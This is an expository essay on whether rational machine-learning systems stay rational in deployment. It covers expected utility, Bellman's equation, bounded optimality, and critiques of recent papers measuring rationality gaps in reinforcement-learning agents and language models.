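# Whether rational machine-learning systems stay rational in real-world use

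## What textbook AI means by a rational agent

In artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a system that picks the available action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that scores each possible outcome, and expected utility is the average of those scores over the outcomes the agent considers possible, weighted by how likely each one is. AI researchers took the idea from economics and philosophy, and it gave the field a definite goal. A program that sorts letters or plays chess is rational to the extent that its choices maximise the score its designers specified, given what it has observed so far.

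Designers write down that score, collect data and build a model in one setting, and the system then works in another. Deployment, the use of a trained system on the real task outside training and testing, can differ from training in all these respects. Whether a system that meets the textbook standard still chooses well in deployment depends on the standard's assumptions.

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys how the field uses the word "rational" and finds no unified definition. It adopts a classification from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which groups definitions by whether they concern reasoning or behaviour, and by whether the standard is human or ideal. The expected-utility agent is defined by ideal behaviour, so its internal workings matter only insofar as they lead to the right action.

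### Expected utility, and a shop

The formula needs a set of acts $A_i$, a set of states of the world $S_j$ that the agent does not control, and the outcome $O_{ij}$ of each act in each state. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an act as

$$EU(A_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(S_j)\,u(O_{ij})$$

where $p$ is a probability and $u$ a utility. The rational agent takes an act for which this sum is largest.

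The sizes of the utilities matter, and not only their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a worked case of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered scores 5, getting wet scores 0, and walking dry and unencumbered scores 10. Taking the umbrella comes to 5 and leaving it comes to 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now rescore the same outcomes as 4, 2 and 8. Their order from best to worst has not changed, but leaving the umbrella comes to 4.4 against 4, and the advice flips. So a designer can rank every outcome correctly and still get the objective wrong. (The objective is whatever quantity the builders set a system to maximise or minimise. Utility, reward and, with the sign reversed, loss are other names for it.)

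A small stocking problem shows the whole calculation. Each morning a shopkeeper buys $q$ units of an item at 2 apiece and sells them during the day at 5. Any units left at closing time are worthless. Demand is uniform between 0 and 100, meaning every level is equally likely. The shopkeeper knows this distribution but not what today's demand will be.

With probability $q/100$ demand falls short of $q$, and in those cases it averages $q/2$. Otherwise the shop sells all $q$ items. Expected sales are therefore

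$$\frac{q}{100}\cdot\frac{q}{2}+\left(1-\frac{q}{100}\right)q \;=\; q-\frac{q^2}{200}$$

and expected profit is five times that, less the $2q$ paid to the supplier:

$$5\left(q-\frac{q^2}{200}\right)-2q \;=\; 3q-\frac{q^2}{40}$$

The slope of this curve is $3-q/20$, which reaches zero at $q=60$, where expected profit is 180 − 90 = 90. The same answer follows more quickly from the sixtieth item, which sells on 40% of days and so brings in 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average, exactly what it cost.

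Regret is the expected value an agent loses by following a given policy instead of the best one, where a policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. For the shop, the regret of ordering $q$ is $(q-60)^2/40$. Stocking the average demand of 50 gives up 2.5, and stocking enough for the busiest possible day gives up 40. Regret judges an order by its expected value, without hindsight. A shopkeeper who orders 60 loses 20 on a day when only 20 customers come, and loses money on about one day in four, but 60 is still the best order given what the shopkeeper knew. A shopkeeper who could foresee each day's demand would average 150, which is 60 more than the best order earns on average. No policy that works from the original shopkeeper's information can recover that difference.

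The example treats money as utility. This is a simplification, because an extra coin is worth less to the rich than to the poor, as Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738. But it causes little error for a shop making small bets every day.

### What the axioms prove

The best-known justification for maximising an expectation, rather than guarding against the worst case or following some other rule, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and imposed four axioms:

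- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: for any middling option, some gamble between a better and a worse one is exactly as good.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two options, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

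An agent whose preferences satisfy all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived both a utility function and a single probability function from preferences among acts alone. His derivation relies on some odd assumptions. As Thoma explains, it requires that for every outcome, some act produces that outcome in every state of the world, so there has to be an act that causes great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

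These theorems concern coherence, the consistency of an agent's choices with one another. They do not guarantee success. Suppose a second shopkeeper is convinced that demand is uniform between 0 and 10. The same derivation gives an expected profit of $3q-q^2/4$, a best order of 6 and a forecast profit of 9. This shopkeeper's preferences can satisfy every axiom. In the real shop, an order of 6 earns 17.1 on average, which is more than the forecast but 72.9 less than the best order would earn there. Theorists disagree over whether to blame such a loss on the theory or only on the beliefs that went into it, but the axioms do not rule it out.

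The theorem also does not show that an agent has anything inside it that corresponds to the utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that an agent whose choices fit expected-utility maximisation also fits other descriptions, including some in which it fails to maximise expected utility and its beliefs break the laws of probability. The mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer the description of the agent as an expected-utility maximiser.

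Connecting expected value to actual results takes a further argument, which usually relies on repetition. If the shop faces the same distribution of demand every day, and each day's demand is independent of the others, then by the law of large numbers, the probability that the average daily profit from ordering 60 is close to 90 approaches 1 as the number of days grows. The argument needs both conditions. The encyclopedia's counterexample is repeated courses of antibiotics, where remaining sick after the first course makes the next one more likely to fail, because resistant bacteria have had a chance to spread. Many decisions also come up only once or twice in a life, which is too few times for the results to average out.

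Still, expected utility remains the prevailing account of how to choose means to given ends. A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the main challenges to it as unbounded values, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

### The same ideal over time and in learning

An agent that acts repeatedly cannot judge an action by its immediate payoff, since today's action changes what is possible tomorrow. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking an action in a state, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for where the agent lands next. "Markov" is the name of an assumption: the next state depends on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting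 state is the expected sum of its rewards,

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The highest achievable value, $V^{*}$, satisfies an equation that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\right]$$

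The optimal value of a state is the best combination of immediate reward and expected discounted value of the next state that any available action offers. With finitely many states and actions and $\gamma$ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. It can be found by substituting any guess for $V^{*}$ into the right-hand side, then repeatedly substituting the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

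Suppose the shop's leftovers keep overnight instead of being thrown away, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The state is now the stock on the shelf each morning. An unsold item saves the shopkeeper 2 tomorrow, worth 1.8 today, so one item too many costs only 0.2, while a missed sale still costs 3. The best policy is to fill the shelf up to about 94 every morning. Customers and prices are the same as before, but keeping the leftovers raises the best stock level by more than half.

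All of this assumes that the agent knows the true $P$ and $R$. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without them and must estimate what it needs by trial and error, but the goal is still the policy that solves Bellman's equation.

Supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict outcomes $y$ from inputs $x$ by studying examples, applies the ideal under different names. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction's error. The learner wants the predictor $f$ with the smallest expected loss over the distribution $D$ from which real cases come. It does not know $D$, so it minimises the average loss on the $n$ examples it has:

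$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation, and $\mathcal F$ is the model class, the set of predictors from which the learner may choose. There are guarantees for it. In the simplest case the class has $K$ members and losses lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss of the chosen predictor exceeds that of the best member of the class by no more than

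$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

which shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. The proof needs the examples to be independent draws from $D$, and it promises good performance on further draws from that same $D$. It also compares the winner only with other members of the class. If every member is bad, the guarantee holds and the predictor is bad.

A shopkeeper who does not know the distribution of demand can learn how much to order from a record of past demand. If each missed sale counts as a loss of 3 and each wasted item as a loss of 2, the order that minimises the average loss covers demand on 60% of the recorded days. With 100 independent days on record, the average regret is about 0.6, against a best possible profit of 90. The textbook method therefore works very well with fairly little data when its conditions hold.

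### Small worlds

Savage himself thought his theory had a limited range. His 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, contrasts two proverbs, "look before you leap", which stands for his own approach, and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore uses them to define a small world as one where you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one where you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. Savage's son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), quotes his father's two everyday examples of where the "look before you leap" principle can't be followed in practice, planning a picnic and playing chess.

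The restriction makes sense because the axioms require an agent's judgements about every contingency to be consistent, and an agent can check that only if it can list the contingencies. This is easy for the example shop, which has one choice to make and one unknown number. A real shop can't do it, because its list of possible days would probably omit some rival that might open across the road or some product recall.

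Actual decision-makers cut the large problem down to a small one and solve that. Thoma cites the philosopher James Joyce's view that this is legitimate to the extent that the agent is justified in believing that the full problem, with every relevant eventuality spelled out, would have the same solution. That seems a good test for a machine-learning system, whose inputs and outputs are always a coarse version of some larger situation. The test is demanding because the justification has to come from outside the small problem. Thoma also points out that it may be too strict, since an agent might sensibly accept an answer that is close enough if working out the exact one takes too much effort.

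Chess is a hard case for a different reason from the picnic, where nobody can list what might go wrong. The rules of chess define every possible game, but there are too many to work through.

### Rationality on a real machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) addresses that second difficulty and distinguishes four things people might mean by a rational machine.

A perfectly rational agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given the information it has acquired. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. Programs with this property exist but are of little practical use. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.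 A natural fix is metalevel rationality, in which the agent also optimises its own deliberation by picking the best combination of computations and action for each decision. But deciding what to compute is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem.

Russell and Subramanian's own proposal, bounded optimality, moves the optimisation somewhere else. They ask for the best program, where the earlier notions ask for the best action or the best train of thought. Write $f$ for an agent function, a mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, and $V(f,\mathbf E)$ for the expected utility it produces over a set of environments $\mathbf E$, each weighted by its probability. Perfect rationality is then

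$$f_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_f V(f,\mathbf E)$$

with no limit on $f$. Let $M$ be a particular machine and $\mathcal L_M$ the set of programs it can run. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M} V(l,M,\mathbf E)$$

The machine has finite memory, so it can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must do best. An agent can therefore meet this standard by definition, which is the main reason given for proposing it. The other reason is that programs are what designers control. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell informally explains the idea as the best program for a machine that can do only so much computation before the world changes.

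Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that reads addresses on letters and must route each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several recognition procedures, each with a running time and a quality (the expected reward for acting on its answer). If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time reduces the reward by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after that reduction. In their example of an uncertain deadline, three procedures of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first 10 seconds. When the deadline comes, the machine acts on the best answer it has finished. Running all three from fastest to slowest has an expected value of 0.25. Running only the highest-quality procedure has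 a lower expected value, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because 70% of the time the next letter arrives before it finishes.

Bounded optimality is easy to confuse with bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Simon wanted to replace the all-knowing decision-maker of economics with behaviour that fits the information and computing power an organism has. His best-known version is satisficing, which means choosing the first option that meets a preset level. (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's account of Russell's four notions lists bounded rationality in place of the 1995 paper's metalevel rationality.) Bounded optimality is still a strict form of maximisation, because the program must be the best one the machine can run. Proving that a program is the best is feasible for a letter sorter of this simple design but far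 harder for anything complicated. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot name the optimal chess program for a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory.

### The conditions the ideal relies on

The expected-utility formula, Bellman's equation and empirical risk minimisation lean on much the same assumptions. In the shop they look like this.

1. The objective is the right one. Profit on this item is all the owner wants, with no concern for waste or for the customer who leaves with nothing.
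2. The data are representative. The recorded days are a fair sample of the days on which the shop will sell.
3. The model class contains the truth. Among the patterns of demand that the agent can represent is the real one.
4. The world stays as it was. Demand next month follows the same distribution as last month.
5. The estimates are accurate. Even a fair sample is finite, and the highest estimated profit may belong to an order whose estimate happens to be too high.
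6. There is enough computation to find the best action before the moment for it has passed.
7. The surroundings do not react. Customers do not change their habits because of what the shop stocks. Savage built this in, since his theory requires a description of the world in which an act does not alter the probability of any state. Richard Jeffrey's later version allows such influence by using probabilities conditional on the act, but then somebody has to know what those are.

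Bounded optimality relaxes only the computational requirement. The designer still supplies the utility function and the probabilities over environments, so a program can be optimal for environments it will never run in. Nothing in the calculation reveals this mismatch either. The shopkeeper who thinks demand stops at 10 orders 6 by the same steps that would lead to an order of 60 under a different belief about demand.

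## Measuring how much rationality is lost in deployment

The shopkeeper who believes that demand never exceeds 10 units will order 6 a day. In the real shop, where demand runs up to 100, that order forgoes 72.9 a day on average. The shopkeeper is still perfectly rational by the subjective standard, which requires only the best action according to the agent's own beliefs, and has lost only success. But the shopkeeper falls far short of the objective standard, which requires the best action given how the world really behaves.

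Both standards use the same formula. Let $b$ be a probability distribution over what might happen. The loss from taking action $a$ is then

$$\text{loss}_b(a)=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_b\big[u(a')\big]-\mathbb{E}_b\big[u(a)\big]$$

Ordering 6 has a loss of 0 if $b$ is the shopkeeper's own beliefs, and a loss of 72.9 if $b$ is the true distribution of demand. The second loss is the shopkeeper's regret.

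### Blaming the theory, the inputs or the chooser

The subjective standard fits a common defence of decision theory, that its advice is conditional on its inputs. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, lists those inputs as the available actions, the uncertain state of the world, the utility function and, in the Bayesian version, the probabilities. Nothing in the theory guarantees that these inputs are right, so a bad month in the shop is evidence against the shopkeeper's beliefs about demand, not against the theory.

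Andrew Gelman makes a similar argument in *Against shallow anti-rational humanism*. He quotes Hullman's challenge to critics to name a better way of evaluating and improving decisions, and he attributes the failures of crude decision analysis to bad inputs. A commenter who worked with him on radon in houses gives an example of the inputs. Researchers know fairly precisely how radon levels vary within a county, but much less about how dangerous it is to breathe the gas's decay products. How much a household would pay to reduce its risk of early death is a personal matter. The calculation returns a best decision whatever values are entered.

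Critics object partly to how a problem is set up, before any values go in. Benjamin Recht (2026), in *The Irrational Decision*, says the idea that every decision is a statistical question of risk dates from the 1940s, and argues that human problems also call for intuition, morality and judgement. On that view, forcing a problem into the form of actions, states and utilities may already do the damage.

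A system can be perfectly rational given its inputs and still lose money every day, so the conditional defence, though it seems right, is little use to someone deciding whether to deploy a system. The system's builders also chose many of those inputs, so they are partly responsible for them.

One can also judge an agent by the information it had, which may support better beliefs than the ones it holds. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) applies this standard to experiments on people who make decisions with the help of charts or AI predictions. The participant sees a signal that carries information about an uncertain state. An ideal agent would use Bayes' rule to turn the signal into beliefs about the state, then choose the action with the highest expected score. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers may blame a loss on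 biased decision-making only if they gave participants enough information to identify that action. As with regret, hindsight doesn't count. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day is not a mistake if the forecast made it the better bet. If researchers don't explain the scoring, participants will guess at different goals, and nobody can compare their answers. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

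In a blog post about an earlier draft, Hullman lists four sources of loss that a well-specified experiment can separate. Suppose the shop's previous owner left a notebook of daily demand. A shopkeeper who can't read the handwriting suffers receiver loss. One who reads it correctly but keeps the old belief suffers updating loss. One who learns the true distribution but then orders the average demand suffers optimisation loss, which comes to 2.5. If there was no notebook, the entire 72.9 is prior loss (the result of starting with the wrong beliefs), and the order of 6 was not a flawed decision. We can likewise ask whether a trained system's data supported a better action.

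### The rational risk gap

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, choose the objective standard for two practical reasons. Modern training is vast and mostly opaque, so determining what an agent could have worked out may be intractable. Measuring behaviour also shows more directly how the agent will affect people.

Their agent acts for $H$ steps per episode and collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Write $Q^{*}_h(s,a)$ for the expected reward from step $h$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally after that. A dagger marks quantities that belong to deployment, so $Q^{*,\dagger}_h$ is the same thing computed for the deployment environment. A perfectly rational action $a^{\circ}_h$ is one that maximises $Q^{*,\dagger}_h$. For any other action, the rational value loss is

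$$\mathcal{L}(a_h,s_h)=Q^{*,\dagger}_h(s_h,a^{\circ}_h)-Q^{*,\dagger}_h(s_h,a_h)$$

The agent doesn't need to have had any way of knowing better. Summing the expected loss over an episode, with states drawn from those that policy $\pi$ actually visits in deployment, gives the expected rational value risk:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}^{\dagger}\Big[Q^{*,\dagger}_h(s_h,a^{\circ}_h)-Q^{*,\dagger}_h(s_h,a^{\pi}_h)\Big]$$

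The expected rational value risk is the policy's regret in deployment, which is the difference between what the best policy would earn there and what $\pi$ earns. Each action's loss is the amount by which it lowers the highest total reward still achievable, and adding up these losses along the agent's path gives the regret. This follows from Bellman's equation, provided that the best policy is among those allowed.

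Nobody knows $Q^{*,\dagger}$ before deployment, so Qian and colleagues define an empirical rational value risk, $\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)$, which averages the same kind of loss over $T$ training episodes but uses the training environment's $Q^{*}$ instead. The rational risk gap is the absolute difference between the rational value risk and its empirical version, $|\mathcal{R}(\pi)-\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)|$.

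Deployment loss can't exceed training loss plus the gap, so an agent with a small training loss and a small gap is nearly rational in deployment. A small gap alone doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that is equally irrational in training and deployment has no gap. Suppose three shopkeepers train in a small shop, where demand is uniform between 0 and 10, and then move to the shop where it is uniform between 0 and 100. Each keeps ordering the same amount as before.

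| Daily order | Loss in training | Loss in deployment | Rational risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 24 | 32 | 32.4 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 104 | 0 | 104 |

Ordering 60 is perfect in deployment but has the largest gap of the three policies. Ordering 24 is a poor policy in both shops, and its gap is almost zero.

### What the bound contains

Qian and colleagues split the gap into two parts. The extrinsic part comes from differences between the training and deployment environments. The intrinsic part comes from the difference between the training environment and the finite set of episodes the agent experienced there. For a shopkeeper, the extrinsic part arises because the new shop has different customers, and the intrinsic part arises because the recorded days were, by chance, an unrepresentative sample of the old shop's customers.

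They then prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is no more than $2(B_{\text{ext}}+B_{\text{int}})$, where $B_{\text{ext}}$ limits the extrinsic part and $B_{\text{int}}$ the intrinsic part:

$$B_{\text{ext}}=HL_s\Big[W_1(p_0^{\dagger},p_0)+H(L_p+1)\,W_1(p^{\dagger},p)\Big]$$

$$B_{\text{int}}=3H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4H/\delta)}{2T}}+2\sum_{h}\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h+HL_{\Pi}\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|}$$

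$W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the earth must be moved to turn one pile into the other. The constant $L_s$ is an upper bound on how sharply value changes between neighbouring states, $L_p$ on how quickly a change in the world's responses spreads to the states an agent visits, and $L_{\Pi}$ on how much a change of policy alters the values encountered.

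| Term | What it accounts for | With unlimited training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1(p_0^{\dagger},p_0)$ | Episodes begin in different states | Remains |
| $W_1(p^{\dagger},p)$ | The world responds differently to the same action | Remains |
| $\sqrt{2\log\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert}$ | Earlier versions of the policy generated the training data ($\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert$ is the number of actions) | Remains |
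| $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h$ | Rademacher complexity: how well the class of value functions can fit pure noise | Remains in the stated result, though for many classes it shrinks |
| $\sqrt{\log(4H/\delta)/2T}$ | The number of training episodes is finite | Vanishes |

More experience in the training environment therefore doesn't reduce the two terms that measure how far deployment differs from it. The term for the world's responses also grows with the square of the episode's length, because an agent that ends up in the wrong state continues from there. This term uses the largest distance over all states and actions, so a single odd response in a rarely visited state can determine that distance.

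The policy term looks like an artefact of the proof. It bounds a distance between policies that cannot exceed 1 by definition, but the bound is a square root that is at least 1.18 whenever there are two or more actions. Replacing the square root with 1 would give a tighter bound that doesn't depend on the number of actions.

One extension of the theory allows the reward at each step to differ between training and deployment by up to $\varphi$, which adds $H(H+1)\varphi$ to the bound. For $H = 100$ steps and $\varphi = 0.01$, this adds 101, which is more than any policy could earn in an episode.

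The other extension addresses the problem that, outside toy problems, nobody knows $Q^{*}$ even for the training environment. Qian and colleagues replace it with the agent's learned estimate $\hat{Q}$ and measure how far each action falls short of the best action according to $\hat{Q}$. If $\hat{Q}$ is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the bound grows by $2H\epsilon$. But an agent that always takes the action with the highest $\hat{Q}$ scores zero on this metric, however bad $\hat{Q}$ is. The result then depends entirely on $\epsilon$, which is as hard to determine as $Q^{*}$. So in any realistic problem, the part of this objective measure that can be computed is just the subjective measure.

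### Taxis and cliffs

The experiments use two standard toy environments that are small enough to calculate $Q^{*}$ exactly. In Taxi-v3, which has 500 states, the agent drives a taxi around a grid to collect a passenger and deliver them to a landmark. In Cliff Walking, which has 48 states, the agent has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping off a cliff, which carries a penalty of 100. The agent learns with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. In the main comparison, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one 10% of the time during training, but always carried out the chosen action in deployment. Qian and colleagues trained for 5,000 episodes and repeated each run with five random seeds.

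They expected regularisation to reduce the gap, because it limits how complicated a value function the network can learn. They give the most detail on $\ell_2$ regularisation, which penalises large weights.

| $\ell_2$ strength | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff: gap | Cliff: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 ± 22.91 | −42.84 | 206.67 ± 26.50 | −96.34 |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 15.07 ± 5.71 | −16.16 | 150.13 ± 18.08 | −43.24 |
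| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 17.24 ± 5.66 | −18.08 | 204.48 ± 24.52 | −41.86 |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 26.95 ± 25.04 | −13.54 | 167.81 ± 12.83 | −41.74 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 19.31 ± 6.79 | −15.02 | 206.66 ± 46.32 | −41.84 |
| 10<sup>−7</sup> | 16.16 ± 5.55 | −22.18 | 162.72 ± 16.84 | −41.18 |

The results in the table are mixed, although Qian and colleagues describe their experiments as in full agreement with the theory. Every strength of regularisation lowers the average gap in Taxi, but the unregularised runs vary too much to tell from five seeds how large the reduction is. In Cliff Walking, a strength of 10<sup>−6</sup> raises the reward from −96 to −42 but barely changes the gap (206.66 against 206.67). In Taxi, the agent with the best reward has the largest gap of the regularised agents. Correlations between gap and reward run from −0.32 to −0.56, so the gap is related to performance but is a poor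 substitute for measuring it directly.

The other predictions were correct about the direction of each effect. Layer normalisation and weight normalisation, two techniques that rescale quantities inside the network, reduced the gap, as did domain randomisation (varying the environment during training). Raising the rate of random actions in training from 0 to 70% increased the gap. An appendix also measures deployment loss over the states an optimal policy would visit. Puzzlingly, it reports a negative correlation between this loss and the size of the shift, and describes this as consistent with the main result. This may be a wording error.

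The appendix also contains a real case of an agent whose gap is small because it is incompetent. Early in training, the Cliff Walking agent falls off the cliff almost at once, which ends the episode and leaves little time for losses to build up. The gap grows when the agent has learned to avoid the cliff but can't yet find the goal, and shrinks again once it can.

A more basic problem with treating these results as evidence about deployment is that the deployment setting was easier than the training one. The agent trained with random slips and was deployed without them, whereas the usual worry is about an agent that trains in a tidy simulator and then meets a messier world. An agent that has practised with slips has reason to keep away from the edge, which adds only a few steps in a calm world. In the reverse case, the agent would learn to walk along the edge and would sometimes fall once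 it could slip, with a penalty of 100 each time. The Wasserstein distance is the same in both directions, so the bound doesn't distinguish these cases. The experiments also test only which way the gap moves, not how tight the bound is.

### Language models

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, take the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their claim is that training may give a model the right values and the model may still fail to act on them when it answers. Most tests of rationality in language models look at whether a model's choices are coherent with one another. Qian and He measure lost utility instead:

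$$\mathcal{R}(d_{\theta})=\mathbb{E}\big[U(o^{\circ})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[U(o)\big]$$

Here $d_{\theta}$ is a model with parameters $\theta$ together with a method of drawing answers from it, $o$ is a verifier's judgement of an answer, and $U$ scores that judgement between 0 and 1. The circle marks the outcome of rational reasoning, which is the strategy that maximises expected utility. The difference is called rational value risk. Unlike the rational risk gap, it measures the level of loss, so a model that is equally bad everywhere can't get a good score.

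Qian and He tested eight models on six benchmarks, usually with 64 sampled answers per question. In the two chat benchmarks, UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval, a verifier compared each answer with a reference answer, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The verifier was either the tested model or an outside model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qian and He used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a stand-in for perfectly rational conversation, since nobody knows what that looks like.

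| Model | UltraFeedback: judges itself | UltraFeedback: outside judge | AlpacaEval: judges itself | AlpacaEval: outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.119 | 0.221 | 0.122 | 0.402 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.034 | 0.208 | 0.133 | 0.361 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.068 | 0.215 | 0.007 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.069 | 0.122 | −0.002 | 0.079 |

In every case the model loses less utility by its own judgement than by the outside judge's. This is close to the difference between the subjective and objective standards, although the outside judge can also be wrong. It comes from the same family as the model that stands in for rational reasoning, so a shared bias could inflate the measured losses, and no human checked the verdicts. The −0.002 is too small to distinguish from zero, but it illustrates a problem with using a stand-in. A good enough model could beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though no strategy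 can, by definition, beat the rational one.

On the other four benchmarks, a program can check the answers. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, MATH of competition problems, HumanEval of short programming tasks, and MathArena of 60 recent contest problems. A correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and Qian and He set the utility of rational reasoning to 1. The risk is therefore 1 minus the proportion of correct answers, or the error rate. Qwen2.5-72B answers 95.8% of GSM8K problems correctly, so its rational value risk is 0.042.

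This matters for the paper's title because an error rate can't separate irrationality from other causes of error, such as not knowing the mathematics or breaking a formatting rule. Llama-3.1-8B has a risk of 0.530 on MATH, and more than half of that comes from answers that lack the required box around the final result. The formal definition is better suited to measuring irrationality than the experiments are. It compares the model with the best setting of its own parameters, which resembles Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. The experiments replace that benchmark with a flat 1, which assumes that some setting of the model's 8 billion parameters would solve every contest problem.

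The MathArena results need particular caution. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have risks between 0.885 and 0.997, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 have risks of 0.414, 0.431 and 0.510. The settings listed for this experiment cap each answer at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which leaves little room for a contest problem, so the figures shouldn't be taken as the best these models can do. The sample is also small. With 60 problems, Qian and He's theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that an estimate is within about 0.45 of the true value, although resampling the problems gives a margin nearer 0.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two GPT models.

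One test of whether alignment training removes the loss used versions of Tülu 3 from successive stages of training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate good answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains it on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. The last is reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Checked rewards |
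|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (outside judge) | 0.675 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| AlpacaEval (outside judge) | 0.884 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| GSM8K | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| MATH | 0.724 | 0.361 | 0.342 |
| HumanEval | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.602 |
| MathArena, 8B model | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| MathArena, 70B model | 0.976 | 0.938 | 0.940 |

Most of the improvement comes with preference optimisation, and very little of it is on the contest problems. Qian and He conclude that alignment reduces irrationality without removing it, which is a fair reading of the chat benchmarks. But it's hard to see what the remaining 0.342 on MATH has to do with values, since a model with the right goal that couldn't find the answer would produce the same number.

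Repeated sampling provides better evidence for the paper's claim. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and submits its most common answer. A single answer from Tülu-3-8B is wrong 34% of the time on MATH, but a vote among 32 answers is wrong only 18% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the error falls from 10% to 4%. The models get no new information between the first answer and the vote, so they already had what they needed for the better choice. The errors that voting removes therefore meet Hullman and colleagues' test for calling a decision flawed. Tülu's remaining 18% error might be due to ignorance, and voting helps much less on MathArena.

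Qian and He describe the effect of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, as small and inconsistent. That is true of Tülu and Qwen, but Llama-3.1-8B's risk on MATH rises from 0.344 at temperature 0 to 0.530 at temperature 1, a larger change than Tülu gets from voting.

Letting a model reason longer before it answers also lowers its risk, up to a point. On GSM8K, Tülu-3-8B's risk is 0.858 when it must answer immediately, 0.152 with a budget of 256 tokens and 0.123 with 2,048. On MATH, its risk falls from 0.844 to 0.311, mostly within the first 512 tokens. On MathArena, its risk stays high at every budget.

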